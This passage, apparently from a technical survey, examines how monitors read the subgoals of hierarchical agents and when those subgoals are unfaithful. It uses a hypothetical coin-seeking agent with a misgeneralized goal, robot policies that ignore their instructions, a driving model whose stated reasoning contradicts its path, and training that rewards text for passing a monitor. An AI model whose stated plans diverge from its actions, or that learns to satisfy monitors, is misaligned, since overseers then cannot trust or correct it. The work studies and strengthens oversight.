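Switching the matrices on in the right order made the network complete longer journeys, in orders it had never seen, with a high success rate. In the full method, a higher-level network learns without labels to produce these matrices and to decide when to switch between them. The subgoal is then a change to the low-level policy's activations, which is even harder to read than a target state.

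The probe worked well from the middle of the network to its last layer, but steering worked best near the middle. A monitor could therefore read a subgoal accurately from a late layer, where editing it would control the agent less well. A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about the subgoal, but testing whether that information drives the agent's behavior requires an intervention.

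A probe also can output only the labels in its training data, so it has the same weakness as option labels. If that data came only from the coin agent's training levels, the probe might label any journey to the wall "heading for the coin".

### How a decoder can mislead

A decoder learns from states the agent has visited, or from states close to them. It still produces an output for an unfamiliar vector, and that output may resemble the nearest familiar example. In Director, this can happen in the goal decoder, which expands the controller's code into a state, or in the image decoder, which turns that state into a picture. The low-level policy also receives any error the goal decoder makes, so the picture still reflects the goal the policy was given. An error from the image decoder affects only the picture, which then misrepresents that goal to the monitor.

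Decoders also fill in likely details. Suppose a goal vector records that the character is at the end wall, but not whether there is a coin beside it. Director's image decoder and the one that Caselli and colleagues trained both learn by reducing squared error. The picture with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the images that fit the vector:

$$D^*(z)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]$$

If 98% of those images contain a coin in the same place, their average there is 98% coin and 2% background. This would look like an ordinary coin, so a monitor would have no visual hint that the decoder had guessed. If only half of the images contained a coin, the decoder would draw a half-transparent one, which would look odd.

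A decoder may also make the opposite error and leave out things that barely affect its training loss. A small object adds very little to the average error over a whole picture. A coin of 8 by 8 pixels covers 0.13% of an image 224 pixels square. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the coin differs from the background by 0.5, omitting it adds about 0.0003 to the mean squared error. On the same scale, the mean squared error of LePlanner's block-pushing decoder on fresh frames was about four times that amount. A good average score therefore does not show that a decoder would draw the coin. A developer should test this directly, perhaps by measuring the error only on the coin's pixels.

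A better decoder cannot recover information that the vector lacks. Trinh and colleagues suspected that their CoinRun agent's internal representation did not capture the coin. If so, a decoder could not determine from that representation where the coin was. Director's states are less likely to omit the coin, because its world model is trained to reconstruct the whole image, but a small coin may still contribute little to the reconstruction error.

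### The coin agent's decoded goal

Suppose the two-level coin agent is built like Director. In training the coin was always at the end wall, but now it is on a ledge above the agent. The controller chooses a code, and the image decoder turns it into a picture of the character at the end wall with a coin beside it. This example is hypothetical, since nobody seems to have published decoded goals from a coin agent that learned the wrong goal.

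The picture looks reassuring because it contains a coin, but there is no coin at the wall in this level. One of the decoders may have added it out of habit, or the controller may wrongly expect to find one there. Other pictures would be ambiguous too:

| Decoded goal while the real coin is on the ledge | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The character at the end wall, with a coin | The controller wants the wall and a decoder added the usual coin, or the controller expects a coin there |
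| The character at a bare end wall | The controller wants the wall, or a decoder left out a coin |
| The character on the ledge, with the coin | The controller wants the coin, or is using the ledge as a step on the way to the wall |
| A smear | The subgoal is unlike any familiar state, or the decoder is poor |

The re-encoding check from LePlanner would help with the first two rows. The developer could take a real frame of the character at a bare end wall, encode it and decode the result. If a coin appeared, the coin in the decoded goal would mean nothing. The same test with a real coin at the wall would show whether the image decoder tends to leave coins out. Neither test would rule out an error in the goal decoder, which might add a coin to the state before the image decoder receives it.

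In the meantime, the monitor should give more weight to the character's position in the decoded picture than to the decoded coin. It can compare that position with the coin's real position in the level. If a series of goals places the character at the end wall and never on the ledge, that would be a reason to stop the agent.

Even a controller with the right goal could fail that comparison. If the agent never stood on a ledge in training, its goal codes may represent "on the ledge, touching the coin" poorly. The controller might then pick the closest code, and the picture could show the character at the wall. Before relying on the pictures, the developer should encode real frames of the character on ledges, compress them into goal codes and expand them again. If the ledge is missing from the result, the agent needs training on more varied levels before anyone can draw strong conclusions from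 its goals.

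## Whether the low-level policy does what the subgoal says

A monitor can read a subgoal correctly and still be misled, because the low-level policy may do something else. A subgoal is faithful only if it both causes the behaviour and matches it, and either condition can fail while the other holds. A coin agent that always walks to the right will appear to obey "walk to the end wall", though the subgoal has no effect on it. An agent that learned two phrases the wrong way round responds to each phrase, but does what the other describes.

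### Routes around the subgoal

The low-level policy receives the scene as well as the subgoal, since climbing a ledge, for example, requires the ledge's location. If the scene alone was enough to predict the right action in training, the policy may have learned to ignore the subgoal.

In some designs, the low-level policy could pursue a wrong goal for other reasons, and the subgoals would not show it. FeUdal Networks and one version of Director give the low-level policy some of the task reward, so it can learn to pursue the task regardless of the subgoal. Some robot policies also receive the overall instruction and could follow that instead of the controller's command, whereas Hi Robot's low-level policy receives only the command. A policy that learned from demonstrations of a few tasks may repeat those tasks whatever the subgoal is.

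### Messages that carry information but have no effect

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) study messages between artificial agents. They use "positive signaling" for messages that are statistically related to what the sender sees or does, and "positive listening" for messages that change what the receiver does. They found that agents can learn positive signaling without positive listening.

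Their agents played simple games in pairs. Both agents could see a table of each player's reward for every combination of actions, which changed every round. They exchanged messages before acting. An agent's message came to predict its own next action, so the agents seemed to be announcing their intentions. But when the researchers altered a message, the other agent's choice of action hardly changed. In 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the measured influence was within 2% of the value that indicates no effect.

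In another run, the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so the original messages could not affect anything. Those messages still predicted their senders' actions about as well as before (0.198 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.202), because each agent used the same internal features to choose its message and its action. When each agent used separate networks for the two, the figure fell to 0.028. The receivers had little need for the messages because they could already infer from the payoff table what the other player was likely to do.

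Both levels of an agent see the same scene, and in FeUdal Networks they even share an encoder. A log in which "climb to the ledge" usually comes just before climbing therefore does not show that the subgoal caused the climb, because the scene could have prompted both. The correlation would still help a monitor while it held, but without a causal link it is most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, where monitors matter most.

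### The swap test

The direct test is to replace the subgoal $g$ with another, $g'$, in the same scene and see whether the behaviour changes to match. This is easy when the low-level policy is a separate component, because a tester can overwrite its input. Holding one of FeUdal Networks' goals fixed for a whole episode was a version of this test.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a formal definition for models that write several steps of reasoning, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, before choosing an action $a$. The model is faithful if, for every step $k$ and every alternative $z_k'$,

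$$P\big(a\mid o,\,z_1,\dots,z_{k-1},\,do(z_k=z_k')\big)=\sum_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K}P(z_{k+1},\dots,z_K\mid z_k')\,P(a\mid z_K)$$

Here $o$ is what the model observes, and $do(z_k=z_k')$ means the tester replaces step $z_k$ in the reasoning with $z_k'$. The sum covers every way the model might continue from the altered step, and the action depends only on the last step. If the tester changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car should turn right, and nothing in the original scene should make it stay in its lane instead.

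That definition is too strict for most two-level agents. With a single subgoal as the only step, it would require the low-level policy to act on the subgoal without looking at the scene. A more suitable standard lets the policy use the scene to work out how to reach $g'$, but not to decide whether to pursue it. One simple score is the change in the probability that $g'$ comes true:

$$\Delta=P(g'\text{ achieved}\mid s,\,do(g'))-P(g'\text{ achieved}\mid s,\,do(g))$$

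The measure that Lowe and colleagues recommend, the causal influence of communication, captures only whether the message matters. Adapted to subgoals, it is

$$I(s)=\sum_{g,a}p(g\mid s)\,\pi_{lo}(a\mid s,g)\,\log_2\frac{\pi_{lo}(a\mid s,g)}{p(a\mid s)}$$

where $p(g\mid s)$ is how often the controller issues each subgoal in scene $s$, and $p(a\mid s)$ is how often the policy takes each action there, averaged over those subgoals.

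Suppose the coin agent is standing under a ledge with the coin on it. The tester supplies each of two subgoals half the time to four imagined low-level policies. Treating "climbs" and "walks to the wall" as the two possible actions gives these results:

| Subgoal supplied | Follows the words | Always walks right | Always goes to the coin | Has the phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Climb to the ledge" | Climbs | Walks to the wall | Climbs | Walks to the wall |
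| "Walk to the end wall" | Walks to the wall | Walks to the wall | Climbs | Climbs |
| Causal influence, $I$ (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in reaching the wall, $\Delta$ | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the policy followed each instruction only 90% of the time, $I$ would drop to 0.53 bits and $\Delta$ to 0.8.

Now suppose the controller has learned the wrong goal and issues "walk to the end wall", which triggers the monitor's alarm. The alarm is correct if the policy follows the words. It is also correct if the policy always walks right, but only by luck, and correcting the subgoal would not help. If the policy always goes to the coin, the alarm is false. If the policy is reversed, the subgoal that leads to the wrong behavior is "climb to the ledge", which looks fine.

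Lowe and colleagues' work also suggests how to run the test. It is safer to substitute a subgoal that the controller issues in similar scenes than to blank out the subgoal, because a network may fail on an input it has never seen even if the subgoal normally carries no useful information. The tester should also calculate the subgoal's influence in each scene before averaging. If the subgoal calls for a left turn in half the scenes and a right turn in the rest, pooling the actions first can hide that the policy follows it every time.

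### Robot policies given an unfamiliar instruction

Two studies come close to running the swap test on robots. In both, researchers rather than a controller gave the low-level policy its instructions, so the results show how such a policy might respond to a controller's subgoals but not which subgoals a controller would set.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested policies on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They first removed the instructions, then gave the policies new ones that could be carried out in familiar scenes. The figures are percentages of trials.

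| Policy | Success with the usual instruction | Success with no instruction | Touched the newly named object | Touched the familiar task's object instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 83.6 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.8 | 63.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 65.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT did what it was told 97% of the time on its usual tasks, so a monitor watching it on those tasks would have had little warning that the wording of its instructions had so little effect on its behavior.

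Some of the failures happened because the policies couldn't do the new tasks, which they had practiced little or not at all in those scenes. But the familiar object clearly distracted them too. When Fang and colleagues removed it and kept the same instructions, the policies touched the right object in 64.4% of trials on average, up from 39.0%.

The policies did use the instructions when the scene alone didn't show what to do. In one group of tasks, the scene was always the same, and success fell to between 3.4% and 10.2% without instructions. Faithfulness therefore depends on the situation as well as the policy, and a good result in one set of scenes may not carry over to another.

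Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, altered instructions or scenes and labelled the behaviour of a robot running $\pi_{0.5}$ in 381 trials. The robot performed a task from its training, or a mixture of such tasks, in 69% of trials. It followed the new requirement, at least roughly, in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. In some trials, the behaviour from training was still acceptable. Excluding the two types of change where that could happen, the share of behaviour from training was 87%.

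The researchers describe the failure with an idealised model in which the policy looks up the training instruction closest to the one it has received:

$$k(g)=\arg\min_j\, d\big(f(g),f(g_j)\big)$$

Here $g_j$ are the training instructions, $f$ turns an instruction into numbers and $d$ measures distance. The policy then performs the movement paired with instruction $k(g)$ in training. A new subgoal can change the behaviour without producing what it specifies, because the policy may switch from one familiar task to another. A test that checks only whether the behaviour changed would count this as a success.

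When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so the real policy was not just replaying movements. But when they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm went for whatever was now in the named object's old place in all nine trials, and adjusted its reach to the shift. The grasp would look smooth and competent to a person watching, even though the arm was grasping the wrong object.

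Chen, Hou and colleagues also intervened inside the network. During a task, they kept replacing the internal state that the action component reads with one computed from a different task's instruction and starting image. The arm then ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 trials without the replacement. It never completed the other task, so the replacement influenced the direction of movement but did not fully control the arm. The replacement state also contained visual information, so the effect cannot be attributed to the words alone.

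### Training a policy to use its instructions

The same study's remedy is to show the policy the same instruction in scenes that call for different actions, so it has to use the instruction and the scene together. In simulation, $\pi_{0.5}$'s average success when objects had swapped places rose from 36% to 59%. With the same number of demonstrations, success on a real robot arm with the objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

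The scenes must also look different. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. For the coin agent, this suggests training the low-level policy on "touch the coin" in levels where the coin is in visibly different places.

Fang and colleagues instead adjust the actions while the robot is running. They compute one action with the instruction, $a_g$, and one without it, $a_\varnothing$, and then exaggerate the difference:

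$$a=a_\varnothing+\omega\,(a_g-a_\varnothing)$$

Setting $\omega=1$ gives the ordinary action, and a larger value strengthens the effect of the words. With a separately trained vision-only policy supplying $a_\varnothing$, $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the named object in 46.3% of trials, up from 30.8%. A monitor might also use the difference $a_g-a_\varnothing$, though nobody seems to have tried it. A value close to zero would suggest that the subgoal has little effect on the action at that moment.

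### Subgoals the agent never reaches

A subgoal can completely control an agent's behaviour without describing where the agent will end up. If each subgoal lasts ten steps and the coin is ten steps to the right, a controller correctly pursuing the coin could issue "walk to the end wall", which is beyond it, and choose a new subgoal when the agent reaches the coin. The wall then only sets the agent's direction, and a monitor that treats it as the target will raise a false alarm.

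Training methods differ in how far they encourage the low-level policy to follow its subgoals. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem for controllers early in training. When a subgoal leads to a poor result, the controller cannot distinguish a bad subgoal from a failure by the low-level policy to carry it out.

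In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018) replace missed subgoals in the stored experience with the states the agent actually reached. If the controller sets the ledge as the subgoal and the agent ends up on the floor beneath it, the method records the floor as the subgoal. The controller thus learns the value of reaching each place as though the low-level policy always reached its subgoal. In some episodes the method also tests subgoals without random exploration and penalises the controller for those the agent misses. Both steps favour subgoals that match where the agent actually goes.

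*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that HIRO, the method from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, instead replaces the recorded subgoal with the one that would make the low-level policy most likely to take the actions it actually took. This links a subgoal to the behaviour it triggers rather than the place it names, so the controller could learn to aim too far, as in the earlier example of the coin agent's short jump.

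Kreidieh and colleagues instead add the low-level policy's success to the controller's own objective:

$$\eta_m'=\eta_m+\lambda\,\eta_w$$

Here $\eta_m$ is the controller's expected task reward, $\eta_w$ is the low-level policy's expected reward for achieving subgoals, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on $\eta_w$. In a task where a simulated robot collects apples and avoids bombs, $\lambda=0.01$ raised the best score from 3.04 to 4.10, and the low-level policy also met its subgoals better. Larger values slowed or stopped training. However, a controller could also increase $\eta_w$ by setting subgoals that match what the low-level policy was going to do anyway. A monitor would then be reading subgoals that match the behaviour but don't influence it.

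*Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) takes a harsher approach. It gives the controller no reward for a failed subgoal and removes the rest of the episode from the controller's training record, so the controller also loses all later reward.

When subgoals are positions, it is easy to measure how closely the low-level policy follows them. *S3* (2026) calls the agent's state when a subgoal expires the "landing state". A monitor could record the distance between each subgoal and its landing state. If the distance is usually large, landing states are a better guide to what a subgoal means than the subgoal itself. The survey *Physical AI* also recommends tracking the age of each subgoal, because a robot may still be acting on guidance that no longer suits the scene.

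### Consistency checks on a model that plans and drives

Each driving model that Foutter and colleagues studied describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it (for example, "yield" or "turn right") and then outputs 24 positions for the car to pass through over the next six seconds. It has no separate controller, and the named manoeuvre is the nearest thing to a subgoal.

The swap test is impractical as a training objective here, so the researchers use consistency instead. They check five links in the chain, including whether the justification fits the scene and whether the path fits the named manoeuvre, and a trace passes only if all five links pass.

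A model can pass this test without being faithful, because it can choose its path in some other way and write a sensible explanation to go with it. The coin agent that always walks right would pass if its controller wrote "the way is clear, so walk to the end wall".

Foutter and colleagues also prove that a faithful model with a perfect judge would always pass. The proof assumes that each step follows from the last when the words have their ordinary meanings. A model whose words had drifted from those meanings could fail the checks even though its text fully controlled its actions, as the reversed coin agent does. A failed check is therefore a reason to distrust a literal reading of the text, but it does not prove that the text has no effect.

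The first analysis compared 200 driving samples from two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, one trained on demonstrations and one that had further reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether they fitted the scene. The further training often made the predicted path more accurate even where the explanation was unchanged or worse. This suggests that the explanation and the path are only loosely connected, though nobody altered an explanation to see what the car would do.

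The researchers then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge each link. Its labels came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its accuracy on held-out examples, averaged so that both verdicts counted equally, was 87%. They used its verdicts as a reward for a driving model, alongside accuracy. On about 20,000 German scenes, the results were:

| Training | Average error in the path | All five links consistent | Path fits the named manoeuvre |
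|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 60.1% |
| Plus reward for accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% | 73.6% |
| Plus reward for accuracy and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% | 82.5% |

In more than a sixth of cases, even the best model named a manoeuvre that did not fit its own path. Part of the gain in consistency may also come from the model learning to produce what Gemini scores highly, because Gemini both supplied the critic's labels and scored the final results. This training rewards text for passing a monitor, which Google avoids doing with its own models' reasoning.

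One comparison model received a higher reward when its path was more likely given its own reasoning than given reasoning for a different manoeuvre, which is close to the swap test. Its overall consistency was 43.9%, hardly better than that of the model rewarded for accuracy. But consistency is the wrong measure for this method, because the method was meant to make the path depend on the text. The study does not report whether it succeeded in doing so.

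Finally, the researchers edited a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, into 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of them, but its reasoning responded properly in only 18.2%. The two responded together, in a way that fitted the hazard, in 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three. Because the edits changed the scene and not the text, they show whether the reasoning and the path respond together, not whether one causes the other. In one of the more worrying mismatches, a model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

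### Choosing actions that fit the plan

If a policy does not reliably follow its plan, a separate check can reject actions that depart from the plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, built such a check for a single robot model that, like the driving models, both writes its next step and acts. They define the faithfulness gap as the mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the actions. On the familiar tasks they checked, the plans were always correct, and most failures came from the actions.

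After the model writes a step such as "pick up the soup", the system does the following:

1. The model generates ten possible sequences of actions.
2. A simulator predicts the outcome of each.
3. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written step.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The check raised success on familiar tasks by 8%, to between 94% and 97% depending on the training data. On new combinations of familiar skills, choosing among ten sequences instead of using just one raised success by up to 15%. With an unfamiliar camera angle and background, the system succeeded in 45% of trials, over 17 percentage points more than the next best method.

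Besides improving performance, the check gives the plan's text influence over behaviour, because a different plan would lead the checker to accept different actions. This holds even if the text has little effect on what the model proposes. But the checker can only choose among those proposals. If the coin agent's low-level policy produced ten ways of walking to the wall, the checker could not make it climb. The experiments also used the simulator itself to predict outcomes, whereas a real robot would need a learned world model, which would make mistakes. With the check in place, a coin controller with the wrong goal would reach the wall more reliably, though a monitor would have better grounds for believing its subgoals.

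### Changing the words to fit the actions

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* works in the opposite direction, and it does use a separate controller. The controller, a version of Google's Gemma 3, writes a subtask, and a small robot policy called SmolVLA turns it into movements for pushing blocks around a table. A third model scores how well each subtask fits the image and the resulting movement. The system generates several subtask-movement pairs, picks the best and worst, and trains the controller to prefer the better wording, leaving SmolVLA unchanged.

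| Source of the subtask | Word overlap with human subtasks (BLEU) | Average error in the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 0.158 |
| Controller before alignment | 0.111 | 0.164 |
| Controller after alignment | 0.063 | 0.163 |

The controller's subtasks differed considerably in wording from the human ones, yet SmolVLA's movements stayed almost the same. The paper takes this as a sign that the controller's subtasks are useful, but the result would be equally expected if SmolVLA made little use of the subtasks. The paper includes no swap test that could distinguish these explanations. A measure of overall similarity in meaning also barely changed, so the new subtasks may have meant much the same as the human ones. Even with human subtasks, the direction of SmolVLA's movements had on average almost no relation to the recorded ones, which makes it a poor policy for studying whether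 policies follow their subtasks.

Adjusting the words has a more general problem. If the coin agent's low-level policy always walked right, this kind of training would reward the controller for writing "walk to the end wall". The text would then accurately predict the agent's behavior, and a monitor could use it to stop the agent in time. But it would reveal the low-level policy's habit, not the controller's goal, and the agent would still walk right if the subgoal were replaced with "climb to the ledge".

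## When the wrong goal calls for the same subgoals as the right one

Even if a monitor can read the coin controller's subgoals perfectly and the low-level policy always carries them out, the monitor may not detect that the controller is pursuing the wrong goal, because "jump the gap" is the right subgoal for reaching either the coin or the end wall.

Training removes goals that earn little reward. "Reach the wall" remained because it led to much the same behaviour as "get the coin" in the training levels. In a two-level agent, similar behaviour usually comes from similar subgoals, so most of a misgeneralized controller's subgoals will also suit the intended goal, even if the controller has no intent to hide anything. People checking plans tend to miss errors when the plans look plausible.

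In one game used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Non-distinguishing levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would keep collecting them after it had enough. These agents were flat, but a two-level version would issue the subgoal "get a key" whether its goal was to open chests or to collect keys. If each chest takes one key, the first wrong subgoal would be to get a fourth key, and a monitor would have to count keys to detect the error.

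### Inferring a goal from a sequence of steps

Goal recognition means working backwards from an agent's steps to its goal. In the standard version, the observer has a model of how actions change the world, the starting state, a list of possible goals and some observed steps. In goal recognition as planning, the observer uses planning algorithms to find the goal that best explains the steps. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues explain in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) that most such methods assume a rational agent. These methods compare the optimal plan for each goal with the optimal plan that also includes the observed steps. A goal looks unlikely if those steps would be a detour.

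Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, turn this comparison into a probability:

$$R(\pi,g)=\frac{\text{cost of the cheapest plan for } g}{\text{cost of the cheapest plan for } g \text{ that includes } \pi},\qquad P(\pi\mid g)\propto e^{R(\pi,g)/\tau}$$

Here $\pi$ is the observed steps, $g$ is a possible goal, and a smaller $\tau$ makes detours count more heavily against a goal.

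A level might have a gap, an enemy and a second gap, followed by a ledge with the coin on it. A controller trying to get the coin would issue the subgoals "jump the gap", "get past the enemy", "jump the second gap", "climb to the ledge" and "touch the coin". A controller trying to reach the end wall would issue the same first three subgoals and then "walk to the end wall".

After the three obstacles, $R$ is 1 for both goals, so the steps so far don't distinguish them. If the next subgoal is "walk to the end wall", $R$ stays at 1 for the wall goal. To get the coin, the agent would now have to walk back, climb and touch it, for a total of seven steps instead of five, so $R$ for the coin goal falls to 5/7, or about 0.71. With $\tau=0.16$, the observed steps are about six times as likely under the wall goal as under the coin goal.

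A faster method uses landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) computes each goal's landmarks beforehand and then measures what fraction the agent has achieved. Standing on the ledge is a landmark for getting the coin, but crossing the gap is a landmark for both goals, so it is little evidence of which one the agent has. One version of the method therefore divides each landmark's weight by the number of goals that share it.

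Even the weighted version can mislead a monitor partway through a level. The three obstacles have a weight of ½ each, while "on the ledge", "touching the coin" and "at the wall" each have a weight of 1. Once the agent has passed the obstacles, it has achieved 1.5 of 3.5 for the coin (43%) and 1.5 of 2.5 for the wall (60%). The wall would rank first even for a controller that was about to climb to the coin, because fewer of the wall's landmarks remain. The score measures progress towards a goal, not the probability that the agent has it. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi prove that the correct goal ranks first, possibly in a tie, once the observer has seen the whole plan, but a monitor needs to identify the goal before then.

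The proof also excludes cases where one goal lies on the way to another. If the coin were on the floor in the agent's path, a controller trying to reach the wall would touch the coin on the way. If touching the coin ended the level, the agent would appear to have done what its designers wanted.

### Worst-case distinctiveness

How long can an agent act without giving away its goal? The standard measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the length of the longest plan prefix (opening sequence of steps) that two goals share. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, write it as

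$$wcd(G',G'')=\max\{n \mid \vec{\pi}_n\in \Pi'\cap\Pi''\}$$

where $\Pi'$ and $\Pi''$ are the sets of best plans for the two goals and $\vec{\pi}_n$ is the first $n$ steps of a plan. In their example, a robot starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid, and its two possible goals are the top corners. It can move up four times before it has to turn, so the value is 4. The robot could also turn at once and reveal its goal immediately. The measure gives the longest time the ambiguity can last, which may be much longer than it usually does.

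For the coin agent, each subgoal counts as one step:

| Position of the coin | Subgoals for the coin | Subgoals for the wall | Worst-case distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ledge | Jump, pass the enemy, jump, climb to the ledge, touch the coin | Jump, pass the enemy, jump, walk to the end wall | 3, then the plans fork |
| At the end wall | Jump, pass the enemy, jump, walk to the end wall | Jump, pass the enemy, jump, walk to the end wall | 4, the whole plan |

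Every training level in the CoinRun experiment had the coin at the wall, so an agent seeking the wall would have had the same subgoals as one seeking the coin. A monitor could have read all the subgoals from such a training run without finding any evidence of the wrong goal.

### How much each subgoal should count

Where the plans do fork, Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. For a subgoal $g$,

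$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid g)}{P(\text{right}\mid g)}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(g\mid\text{wrong})}{P(g\mid\text{right})}$$

where "wrong" and "right" refer to the controller's goal.

Suppose the monitor initially assigns a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, to the controller having learned the wall goal. At the fork, a controller with that goal issues the subgoal "walk to the end wall" with probability 0.6, while one with the right goal does so with probability 0.1, perhaps because it sometimes fails to detect the ledge. Each time the monitor observes this subgoal, it multiplies the odds of the wall goal by six, provided the controller's choices are independent.

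| Distinguishing subgoals seen | Odds of the wrong goal | Belief in the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 6 to 99 | 6% |
| 2 | 36 to 99 | 27% |
| 3 | 216 to 99 | 69% |

A shared subgoal has the same probability under both goals, so observing it doesn't change the odds. After the agent jumps a hundred gaps, the belief that it is pursuing the wrong goal would still be 1%. If the controller issues some other subgoal at the fork, which has probability 0.4 under the wrong goal and 0.9 under the right one, the belief drops to about 0.4%.

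A monitor that raised the alarm at the first suspicious subgoal would be wrong about 94% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the starting belief that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, which nobody knows how to set with much confidence. If that belief started at 10%, a single distinguishing subgoal would raise it to 40%.

### Repeated choices are seldom independent

Hi Robot's controller issues a new command about every second. If the coin controller worked this way, three seconds of "walk to the end wall" would produce three entries in the log but probably reflect one decision. Counting each entry as separate evidence would raise the monitor's estimated probability that the agent has the wrong goal to 69%, when it should be close to 6%.

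Choices in separate levels can also share a cause. Suppose every controller either always walks past ledges or never does. One in ten controllers with the right goal always walks past them because it can't recognise them, and six in ten controllers with the wall goal always walk past. The first observation still raises the belief that a controller has the wall goal to 6%. But a controller that walks past once is certain to do it again under either goal, so the second and third observations add nothing.

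Real controllers probably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. To get new evidence, the monitor needs levels where a blind spot for ledges wouldn't explain a missed coin, such as one with the coin in a pit and one with the coin just behind the starting point.

### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model could do this job without anyone writing down the probabilities, but it would need to revise its estimates as evidence accumulated. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four planning problems, with an average of about 14 possible goals per case. Each model received the rules, the starting state, the possible goals and some of the agent's actions, and scored the likelihood of each goal. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest score, even if tied.

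| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models stick to their prior expectations about which goals are plausible. A monitor built on such a model might keep naming the coin as the goal of an agent in a coin game. The early lead of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, is less impressive than it looks because it named 4.9 goals on average at that stage, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method.

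OpenAI's newer, stronger models may do better. However, the test was easier than monitoring in one way. It drew actions from random points throughout each plan, so even a 10% sample could include a late step that revealed the goal. A monitor sees the early steps first, and both of the coin agent's possible goals share those steps.

### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the monitor's list. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that the usual definition of goal recognition assumes the true goal is on that list. To look for goal misgeneralization this way, the monitor's list must therefore include the proxy goal. If the list contains only "get the coin" and "get the coin quickly", the probabilities the monitor assigns to them will add up to 100% however oddly the controller behaves.

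The proxy can be hard to identify even after the agent has failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the CoinRun agent as going to the coin's original location. But in the test with the permeable wall, the agent kept going right. "Go to the old location", "reach the wall" and "go right" all predict that the agent will pass under the ledge, so any of them would have been enough to detect the fault there. But they predict different behaviour in a level that continues beyond the wall.

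The agent's training history can suggest candidate goals. In their maze experiments, Brown and Young found that agents tended to pursue new objects that shared features with the training target, and that shape generally mattered more than colour. Because early goals can persist through later training, a monitor's list should include whatever regularly accompanied reward at any stage. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training tasks, which might help set the monitor's starting beliefs. But training on one feature sometimes changed how much an agent valued another, so a list drawn up this way could still miss the real goal.

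It would also help to record how well the best goal on the list explains each subgoal. If "go back to the start" has a probability of 0.02 under both goals, it doesn't change the odds between them, but a run of such subgoals would suggest that the controller is pursuing a goal that isn't on the list.

### What each interface can distinguish

The form of the subgoals affects whether two goals that lead to the same place look different in the log.

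| Interface | Coin at the end wall | Coin on the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Touch the coin" and "walk to the end wall" differ, if the controller's goal determines the wording | "Climb to the ledge" and "walk to the end wall" differ |
| Decoded image | Both goals give a picture of the coin beside the wall | The character's position differs, though the decoder may draw a coin in the wrong place |
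| Option identity | "Walk right" serves both goals | The options differ if the agent has a separate one for climbing |

Of these, only language might reveal the wrong goal in an ordinary training level. But the word "coin" is evidence only if the controller chose it at least partly because of the coin. The controller might have learned to issue "touch the coin" whenever the wall comes into view, and the log would still look right throughout training.

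A developer could check this by removing the coin and leaving the wall. If the controller still issues "touch the coin", the phrase doesn't track the coin. Unlike in the swap test, the developer changes the scene and watches the controller.

### Broad and narrow subgoals

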